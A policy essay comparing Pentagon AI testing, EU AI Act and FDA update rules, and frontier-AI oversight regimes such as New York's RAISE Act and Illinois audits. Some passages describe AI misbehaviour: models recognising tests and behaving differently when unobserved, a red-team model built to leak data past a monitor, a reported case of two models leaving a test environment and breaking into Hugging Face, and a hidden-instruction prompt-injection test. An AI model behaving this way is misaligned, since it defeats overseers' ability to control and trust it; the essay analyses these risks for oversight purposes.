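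Sometimes an agency gets AI it didn't ask for. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot as an extra. Testing before the award is unlikely if nobody writing the requirements expected AI.

The same agency was much more careful with USAi, a platform that gives federal employees access to chatbots from several companies. Officials run performance tests on the leading models and compare the results over time, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price. They also test products for reliability before awarding multiyear contracts. This is roughly what M-25-22 recommends. The case is easier than most because the agency is choosing among finished products for office work. Outsiders also can't tell how demanding the tests are, because the scores aren't published.

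The clearest example of a disappointing result stopping a project comes from Veterans Affairs, which had paid for a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. The department retired the system in January 2023, before production, because the improvement over existing tools didn't justify the extra cost. No regulator was involved. As the buyer, the department could decide not to continue, a power the Pentagon's test director lacks. But officials didn't write down what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. None of the four agencies systematically recorded such lessons.

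### How far practice follows the rules

The Pentagon's main weakness is that it has too few people to apply the rules. By law, a major weapon still can't enter full production until the Pentagon's testing director has reported, and the services still have their own test agencies. But scrutiny of fast-track programs and smaller AI purchases depends much more on whether someone has time for it.

The Pentagon's responsible-AI office is also short of staff; Oliverio reported that only three of its ten posts were filled. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the GAO report behind that figure, adds that the council coordinating the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 lines of effort in its 2022 plan for responsible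 AI. It has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

The chief AI officer, who oversees this work, reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now comes under the research and engineering office, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The move could bring AI policy closer to the engineers who develop and test the systems, but it also puts another official between the AI officer and the Secretary.

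GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Four reported no requirements that matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases can't represent the 378 AI uses the Pentagon counted in February 2026. Still, an organization that doesn't monitor a system's output is unlikely to notice when the system needs retesting.

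American civilian agencies have sensible advice on testing, but much of it is optional, and GAO's cases are too old to show whether agencies follow it. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to bring their policies into line with M-25-22. A fairer study would count how many agencies, in contracts signed since then, tested the product before the award on data the vendor couldn't see, and how many of those contracts let the agency demand a fix.

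Nobody can compare practice in the EU with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until those rules apply. Even then, outsiders may find the comparison difficult, because the public has no general right to read a provider's technical file.

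## Updated and general-purpose models

A test report or certificate describes one version of a system doing one job. But developers of commercial AI models may replace a version within months, and people use the same model for translation, programming and planning. In July 2026 Bill English, chief AI officer at a federal inspector general's office, said that annual assessments are no longer enough for AI that can change significantly within weeks or months (Bordoloi, 2026, *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*).

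Reassessing the whole system after every change could also do harm by delaying fixes. If the company that sells the substation classifier finds that it overlooks people in fog, electricity workers are safer with a quick correction than with the old version, even if the old version has a valid declaration. Regulators therefore need a way to decide which changes require a new assessment.

### Changes planned in advance

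In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the same customer keeps using it. Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical file.

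Suppose the technical file for the substation classifier provides for retraining every three months on new pictures from the same types of camera. The company may release the new version only if it still detects 99.5 percent of people within five meters. Retraining on those terms needs no new assessment. Adapting the classifier to thermal cameras would probably need one, because the file doesn't cover that change and it could affect accuracy and robustness. Training it to recognize individual workers would change its purpose, and might bring in the stricter rules for biometric systems.

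Under internal control, the company writes this plan itself and decides whether a change fits it. Unless the plan sets a fixed minimum, performance could decline through a series of permitted changes. If each version is allowed to be 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 99.5 to 98.5 percent, tripling the number of people the classifier misses.

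In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes to medical devices. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

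Take a hypothetical program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from one model of camera. Its plan lets the company retrain it for a second model, provided that a test on 400 new patients with the disease shows with 95 percent confidence that sensitivity is at least 85 percent. The retrained program finds the disease in 356 of them, or 89 percent. The lower confidence bound is approximately

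0.89 − 1.645 × √(0.89 × 0.11/400) ≈ 0.864,

or 86.4 percent, so the company can release the update if it also meets the plan's other conditions, such as a minimum specificity. With only 100 patients and the same 89 percent, the bound would be 83.9 percent and the update would fail. The plan therefore needs to fix the size of the test as well as the target.

Suppose the company discovers that the program can also detect glaucoma in the same photographs. The company can't add this function under the plan, however accurate it is, because diagnosing another disease is a new intended use. The FDA would have to review the new use separately.

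The FDA also limits gradual drift between products. A competitor claiming that its device is substantially equivalent to this one must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorized, not a later version updated under the plan.

The American and European rules both let a company set the conditions for an update before anyone knows the result. FDA staff review every such plan, but nobody outside the company has to read the plan for the substation classifier before the sale. Either approach works best when a few measurements capture what could go wrong. For a program with one diagnostic task, sensitivity and specificity capture much of what could go wrong. But an update to a language model could make it better at programming and worse at giving medical advice, and a plan that tested only programming would allow the release.

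### When the Pentagon retests

Besides the retest criteria that each program manager writes, the U.S. Department of Defense's test manual for AI requires a plan to monitor changes in the system's design or environment that may call for more testing. The air force might have to retest a drone's classifier because the enemy has repainted its trucks, even if the company has changed nothing. The repainting wouldn't be a substantial modification under the AI Act, whose definition covers changes to the system or its purpose. The Act leaves changes in the environment to the provider's monitoring after sale.

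Test plans must also state how often developers train the model, whether they do so during the test, and how later performance relates to earlier results. For each retrained model, the plan identifies the necessary regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether an update has broken anything.

An average score can hide such damage. Suppose the old classifier finds the truck in 900 of 1,000 pictures and the new one finds it in 920. The new version may have found 50 trucks that the old one missed, and missed 30 that the old one found. If those 30 were all standing in snow, a unit on a snowy front should keep the old version. Differential testing, one of the methods in the manual, compares the outputs of similar programs and treats disagreements as possible faults. In this example, testers would examine the 80 pictures on which the two versions disagree instead of all 1,000.

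The manual requires testers to keep pace with the model's development and to automate as much of the work as possible, but it sets no deadline.

### The 30-day order

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered the Department of War's chief AI officer to arrange with vendors for the latest commercial models to be deployable within 30 days of public release (*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Department of War, 2026). The Pentagon is to treat this as "a primary procurement criterion" when it buys models. He argues in the memo that troops can't work with models months or years old, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

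The memo's position on testing is less clear. It calls for eliminating "blockers to" a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. Read literally, this could mean removing whatever slows testers down, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth sees testing as an obstacle. The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive parts of the test manual, but not the law that requires operational testing of major weapons.

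The deadline departs sharply from earlier practice. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) reports that all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, doubts that the board can close this gap, because it deals with obstacles one at a time. He wants a standing procedure that would let one service rely on another's certification. At present, if the Air Force certifies a program that predicts engine failures, the Navy can disregard that certification and repeat the work.

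Congress has also tried to speed up approvals. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FY2026 defense authorization act requires officials who authorize cloud-hosted software to meet timelines.

How much testing fits in 30 days depends mostly on what is ready beforehand. If a language model takes five seconds to answer a question and can handle 20 at once, it can answer 10,000 in about 42 minutes. If an expert needs five minutes to grade each answer, grading takes 833 hours, or about a month of full-time work for five people. Specialists could meanwhile spend two or three weeks trying to jailbreak the model. Together, these tests would give a respectable comparison with the previous version, provided the questions, experts and secure computers were ready when the model came out.

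Testers could hardly write a good set of secret questions in the same month, let alone watch a headquarters staff use the model throughout a realistic exercise. A new model may also have abilities that the old questions don't cover. If three vendors each release a new model every two months, the Pentagon has 18 models a year to test. At 30 days each, it would always have one or two tests running.

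Starting before the public release would help. A June 2026 executive order asked developers for a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If the agencies with early access shared their results, the Pentagon would in effect have about 60 days, although a developer might change the model before releasing it.

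### What the Pentagon tested for GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Two months later, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would be added. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official said in June that he expected it in early July, but it arrived on 31 August, more than six months after the announcement. A version of Grok followed the same day.

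The 30-day target may still be possible. The first version of ChatGPT needed an environment separate from the commercial service, and later versions can presumably reuse much of it. How long the next versions take will be a fairer measure.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both new models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for computing environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. A former defense official described the preparation to Nextgov. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The builders also have to track users' permissions, assemble the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it.

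All this is useful evidence about whether the platform can keep the Pentagon's data safe, but weak evidence about whether the answers are right. An OpenAI official suggested using ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and to draft transportation requirements. If a model dropped a line from a list of spare parts, it could ground an aircraft even if it kept every document secret. The Pentagon may have tested for such errors, but it hasn't published any results.

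Officials from both organizations said they did not want the platform's models used for combat. That still leaves a wide range of uses, since the Pentagon offers ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can also make their own versions of ChatGPT for repeated tasks, and in July an Air Force captain was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. The security testers may never have seen the new uses these tools create, and an update to the underlying model could change how all of the tools behave.

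By the end of August, more than 1.7 million of the Pentagon's three million personnel had used the platform, according to MeriTalk. With that many users, even a low error rate produces many errors. If each user asked one question a week and the model made a serious mistake in one out of 10,000 answers, it would make about 170 serious mistakes a week.

### Rules for generative AI

The Pentagon's AI test manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Pentagon's stated reason is that test procedures for these techniques were not yet mature in December 2024, and it promises to update the manual when they are. The manual still requires test plans to allow for hallucinations (nonsensical or unfounded generated content), which are mainly a problem of the generative models it excludes.

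A weapon that contains a language model still needs operational testing under the Pentagon's general rules, but it is not subject to the AI manual's specific requirements, including the independent test dataset and the compulsory attacks. An office chatbot is not part of a weapon program and may never have even an operational test.

Section 1533 of the FY2026 defense authorization act (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025) is meant to fill much of this gap. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team, headed by the chief AI officer, to write a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses or wants to buy. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements, and periods for validating models. It must also let the Pentagon use other agencies' assessments, which could save time on models those agencies have already tested.

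| Deadline | Required step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organizations that will lead on AI in each field |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with it |

By early December 2026, the Pentagon apparently hadn't announced whether the team existed. It may have met the first deadline without saying so publicly, because the law requires it to brief only Congress's defense committees.

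Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, argue that this timetable may be too slow when new models appear many times a year. A vendor that releases a model every two months would release about 12 between the passage of the law and the final deadline. The delay matters less if the team writes procedures that testers can apply to any new version than if it produces a long report on models that nobody uses by then. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing process so that it can adopt advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how that revision would fit with the team's work.

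They also criticize the definition of a major AI system, which requires at least 500 users a year. GenAI.mil easily exceeds that number, but a model that helped 40 planners choose targets would not, although its mistakes could be far worse. The law does tell the team to match the depth of assessment to the risk of the final use and to create a process for approving uses. The Pentagon could therefore approve a general-purpose model for summarizing reports and refuse it for choosing targets. But Congress didn't define the risk levels, and it set no deadline for assessing systems below the threshold.

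A bill from October 2026 would go further on models already in service. It would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The companies' reports would help testers learn of faults and updates, but wouldn't replace testing a model on the Pentagon's own work.

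### Models and products in EU law

Because general-purpose models have many uses, the AI Act divides duties between the company that develops the model and the company that builds a product on it. Since August 2025, model developers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce systemic risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply.

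A general-purpose model doesn't need a conformity assessment or a CE mark, and the robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, not to models on their own. This division makes sense because what counts as "appropriate" accuracy depends on what the model is used for.

Suppose a company builds recruitment software on somebody else's language model. Employment is on the Act's high-risk list, so once the rules apply, the company will have to put the software through the same internal control procedure as the substation classifier. The technical file will have to explain how the company used or modified the outside model. The company will also have to test the software for its intended purpose, so a high score on a general benchmark won't be enough.

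To test robustness, the company could reword 1,000 applications without changing the qualifications. If the software's recommendation changes for 40 of them, wording alone has affected 4 percent of the applicants. To test cybersecurity, the company could then hide an instruction in an application telling the model to recommend that person. It would have to justify its thresholds for both tests.

The company depends on the model's developer for some of the evidence. The developer must provide documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. A written agreement must also cover the information and technical access the company needs to comply, but the Act leaves most of the details to the two parties. A small software company is unlikely to get the access to parameters and training data that Pentagon testers seek in their contracts.

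The developer may also replace the model behind its online service, and the recruitment software may then rank people differently even though the company hasn't changed its own code. The change could be a substantial modification if the company hadn't planned for it and it affects compliance. A careful company would buy access to a fixed version, run its old tests on the replacement, and switch only if the results were acceptable. It would still need the developer to promise not to withdraw the old version before the tests are complete.

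The duties can also pass to a customer. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one, so Article 25 treats the employer as the provider. The chatbot's seller must normally cooperate, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance. The rule is strict but may be hard to enforce, because a manager who pastes applications into a chatbot probably doesn't know that the firm may have taken on a provider's duties.

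The Act's military exclusion covers only uses that are exclusively military, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to civilian customers in the EU keeps its duties for that model even if a defense ministry also buys it. The ministry might benefit from the developer's evaluations and documentation, but its own system would not need a conformity assessment.

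## What oversight of frontier AI could borrow

Rules specific to frontier AI are newer than military testing or product law, and most require developers to produce documents rather than pass a test.

### Rules and testing bodies in December 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, has been able to enforce the legal duties behind it. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It also gives the AI Office a report on each model that poses such risks before putting it on the market. Outside evaluators are supposed to help assess the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

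The EU AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

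Three American states have similar laws. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in its final form in March, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a comparison by the law firm DLA Piper, finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois also requires annual third-party audits from 2028.

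The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework with their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. With each new model, they must summarize their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that doesn't follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million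 for later violations.

Federal AI testing in the United States is voluntary. The center responsible for it, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a center that has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and has stopped publishing its research. It adds that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would answer to two presidential advisers. Some critics fear the arrangement will let politics influence the findings, while supporters hope it will bring the center more money and attention.

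A separate set of federal tests measures how well models can hack. Under the June 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps write a classified benchmark and decides which models reach its threshold. The government then asks for up to 30 days of access to those models before their first release to selected partners. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House finished the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

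The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. It also tests models with their developers' consent, often before release, and looks for dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards.

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence from the developer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are enforceable | Risk framework and a report on each model | AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators |
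| California's SB 53 | In force | Published framework and reports on models, plus risk assessments and incident reports sent to the state | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | State office and attorney general, but no compulsory audit |
| Illinois law | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Annual audit from 2028 |
| US federal tests | Voluntary | Access to the model | CAISSI and security agencies |
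| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Access to the model | The institute |

None of the published rules sets a score that a model must reach. The American hacking benchmark has a threshold, but reaching it means that a model is considered powerful enough to need attention, not that it is considered safe.

### Secret questions and access to the model

The Pentagon's independent test dataset works because the developer never sees the examples and the testers know the mission. Both conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI. A test agency can run a truck classifier on its own computers, but if it tests a language model through the developer's online service, it sends every question to the developer's servers, so the questions may stay secret only until their first use.

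Testers can run the model on government computers instead, or use each question only once. An institute with 6,000 questions that uses 500 on each release could test 12 releases. If three developers each release a model every two months, the questions will last eight months. Scores from different questions are also harder to compare.

Without a mission, testers can still write secret questions about particular dangers, such as planning a cyberattack. A more serious objection is that these questions measure what a model can do, while much of the worry is about what it will do when nobody is testing it. Models increasingly identify situations as likely tests, so good behavior in a test may not continue in ordinary use. Secret questions are therefore worth borrowing to test abilities and accuracy, but testers also need records of what the model did in real use.

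The Pentagon's testers get access to training data and parameters through a contract, and the Pentagon can refuse to sign one that doesn't grant it. A regulator isn't a customer, so it needs a law to get the same access. The AI Act gives the AI Office such a power, and auditors in Illinois will have a right to all the materials they need. A developer can object that parameters account for most of a model's value and that each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Testers can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies.

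Records of how the developer tested the model may be more useful than the parameters. Suppose a flawed safeguard has a 10 percent chance of passing a certain test by luck. If the developer tries 20 versions that are all flawed, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

If a developer runs 20 tests and shows an assessor only the successful one, the assessor can't know about the other 19. Martino Lena argues that developers make many decisions like this, including what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling developers how to make them. This is a modest reform, but it would help a small inspection team decide which records to request.

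### Opponents, users and signatures

Adaptive opposing teams probably transfer better than any other military practice. They work when testers can imitate the real enemy, and people who attack language models often publish their methods, so testers can copy them. But far more people attack a company's models than test them. Five specialists working 40 hours a week for three weeks put in 600 hours. If a million users each spend one minute trying to get around a safeguard, they put in almost 17,000 hours.

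The specialists' time is therefore better spent measuring how much effort a successful attack takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) proposes feeding that measurement into a model of how many attackers would give up, and updating it after release. If a new technique cuts the effort from 50 hours to five, the developer has a reason to act before anyone causes a disaster. The estimate of who would give up is still largely guesswork, especially for a patient foreign intelligence service.

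The opponent can also be the model. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Korbak and colleagues consider an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. A red team builds a model designed to leak it, and the company tests whether its monitoring catches that model. The argument then depends on three claims:

1. The red team got as much leaking ability out of its model as the real agent could have.
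2. The monitoring works at least as well in real use as in the test.
3. The company was cautious when it used the test results to predict the chance of a leak.

The first claim is the hardest to support when the agent is better at hacking than the people who designed the test. Military testers have less experience with this problem, because a drone that fails to find a truck doesn't try to hide the failure.

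Operational tests need typical users with a known job. A general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all with people, but a few trials can still correct what benchmarks suggest. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real tasks by 16 programmers. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the result doesn't describe current models, but it shows that even experts can misjudge how a tool affects their own work.

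It would be sensible to start such trials with the developer's own engineers, who are known users with known tasks and often get a model before anyone else. New York State law requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months or on another agreed schedule. These summaries would be much better evidence if they included trials that tested whether engineers noticed when an agent had done something wrong.

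The Pentagon also requires a named official to accept known risks in writing. The closest rule for frontier AI is Commitment 8 of the EU code, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzes. Under Commitment 8, a developer must make specific people responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

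Most people whom a frontier model could hurt have no representative at the company. An executive who signs to accept a risk on their behalf may also profit from the release, so the signature alone gives the public little protection. But the signature does record who knew about the risk, which could matter later in New York, where a developer can be penalized for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. For the largest risks, a law could also require a public official to sign, which no current frontier rule does.

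### What an envelope could limit

In civil aviation, a declared operating envelope is useful because engineers can list the conditions it covers and the system can reject any others. RAISE borrows a little of this by requiring developers to publish a model's intended uses and its general restrictions. But a company could list "general assistance" as an intended use, which is too broad to test, or prohibit every dangerous use in its terms and test none of them.

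An envelope would be more useful if it limited a model's actions rather than the topics people may discuss with it. A developer could specify which accounts, tools and networks an agent may use, how much money it may spend and how long it may work without a person checking. Software can monitor compliance with most of these limits, much as it monitors whether a helicopter's speed is within the permitted range.

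In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A written limit would have let a monitor treat any connection to an outside company as a breach and cut it off, though the limit alone wouldn't have stopped the models. Such monitoring can do little about dangerous advice, because a chatbot can explain how to make a poison without using any tools.

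### Severity without a failure rate

Civil aviation scales the evidence it requires to how bad a failure would be and how often it might happen. Severity scales can transfer to frontier AI, and RAISE's definition of catastrophic risk is already a crude one. Probability is harder to transfer, because frontier models have caused too few catastrophes to estimate a rate. The FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours isn't a useful guide either, because if a model answers a billion questions a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion answers would happen about once a day.

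Legislators have used training compute as a proxy for risk. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Compute is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. For example, a small model that controls a power station can be more dangerous than a large one that drafts emails.

Frontier AI developers could borrow from the Pentagon's system safety standard, which rates software by how much control it has when nobody can estimate its failure rate. A model that suggests code to a programmer would need basic tests, while one that changes a bank's software overnight without supervision would need secret test questions, adaptive attacks and outside review. The developer would have to assess the most independent use it allows, because customers will probably use the model that way. This wouldn't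 produce a probability of failure, but it would focus testing where a person is least likely to catch a mistake.

### Assessors, updates and recalls

Notified bodies work best when they have a published standard to apply. The Illinois auditors won't have one for frontier AI and will instead check each developer against its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also points out this limitation. Under this approach, a company that promises less can pass its audit more easily.

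Supporters of the audits can reply that a good standard could take years, as the EU's experience with robustness shows. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes the Illinois law as a change from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work. This change is useful even if the procedures are too weak, because regulators and rivals can compare published promises. The public will see less of the audits themselves, because developers can redact the reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the unredacted reports.

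Another difficulty is that in Illinois the developer hires its auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose a customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the federal hacking tests because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that the Pentagon name federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers don't depend on AI developers for money, but many depend on the Pentagon, which is buying the same models and wants them quickly.

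Another solution could build on New York's RAISE Act, which makes large developers share the cost of the state office that administers it. If six developers each paid $2 million into an audit fund, the office could spend $12 million on auditors and choose which developer each one examined. The developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

Whether any of these audits happen depends partly on Congress. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement too, but dropped it during negotiations. A federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the draft passed, it could stop the Illinois audits before they began. It would also have the federal government license independent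 organizations to audit large developers, so its effect on outside assessment would depend on how soon those organizations were ready.

The FDA's practice of agreeing on changes in advance suits a device with one task better than a model with thousands. RAISE leaves each developer to explain how it decides whether a modified model needs a new report. A stricter rule could borrow only a change plan's list of triggers for reassessment, such as a new tool, a longer time without supervision or the removal of a safeguard. Because a harmless change might set off a trigger, the developer could first do a quick comparison with the old version, and do the full assessment only if it finds an important difference.

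Recalls depend on finding a problem and being able to remove the product. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers much faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so models with public parameters need more evidence before release. Switching off a hosted model can do harm if hospitals rely on it. The regulator could reduce that harm by requiring the developer to keep an older, safer version ready.

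Regulators aren't always told about problems in time. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on a model, and disclosures from whistleblowers.

New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Under New York's definition, however, theft of a model's parameters and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. A developer might not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Aviation learned much of what it knows from incidents in which nobody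 died, so borrowing a definition that covers near misses would be better than borrowing the recall power alone.

### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into one argument. A developer states a claim, such as "this agent can't leak customer data", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Kapusta and colleagues propose a similar "assurance case" for the Pentagon. This case is never finished, because a system keeps its assurance only if the program carries out a plan for monitoring and reassessing it.

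A safety case is useful for frontier AI because it doesn't require a failure rate or a complete standard. A reviewer can ask which claim is weakest and what would happen if it were false. If a case rests on five independent claims and the reviewer is 95 percent confident in each, the confidence that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. But nobody has a good method for deciding whether 95 percent is the right number for a claim such as "the monitoring will work as well in real use as it did in the test".

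Developers can also write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe system. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although its safety case had recently been completed. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. AI companies face similar pressure to write the safety case after they have decided to release the model.

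Oversight of frontier AI could use outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to private information. It defines four assurance levels, from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would show a buyer or regulator how thorough an audit was, not just that it took place. The highest level would need tools and expertise that hardly exist yet.

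Other critics doubt that anyone can assess a general-purpose model the way civil authorities assess a product. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, argue that safety depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a model that helps someone write a polite email to colleagues has no information about the malicious software that person will attach. On this view, testers who look only at the model will either miss such misuse or demand that the model refuse ordinary requests, and the better defenses are often outside the model, such as email filters.

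This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one against testing for particular dangers, because some abilities are worrying in almost any context. For example, a model that can leave its test environment by itself can be dangerous without a malicious user. The argument also applies less to an agent with fixed tools and permissions, because its developer controls much of the context.

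Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) see the opposite danger. They argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organizations have lowered the standards for military AI by replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones. They would probably regard most of the difficulties described here as reasons to keep a model out of critical uses until it can meet the old standards. That is reasonable for a weapon or a medical device, which a buyer can refuse, but it doesn't settle what to do about the same model once it is on the internet. In that case, a partial safety case is better than none, provided that the regulator can reject it.

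### One model for a hospital and a defense ministry

Suppose a company sells a new language model to a hospital and a defense ministry. The hospital uses it to draft discharge letters from patient records, and doctors check and sign the letters. The ministry uses it to summarize reports on spare parts and roads for convoy planners. Both buyers want a file of evidence, and the company would prefer to write most of it once.

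| Part of the file | Can the buyers share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, summary of training data, known limitations | Yes | Both use the same model |
| Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, in summary | The danger doesn't depend on the buyer, but the details could help an attacker |
| Comparison of each update with the old version | Yes | It shows both buyers where to look for new faults |
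| Methods for attacking the model | Mostly | The ministry may keep its own methods secret |
| Operating envelope | No | The records, tools and permissions are different |
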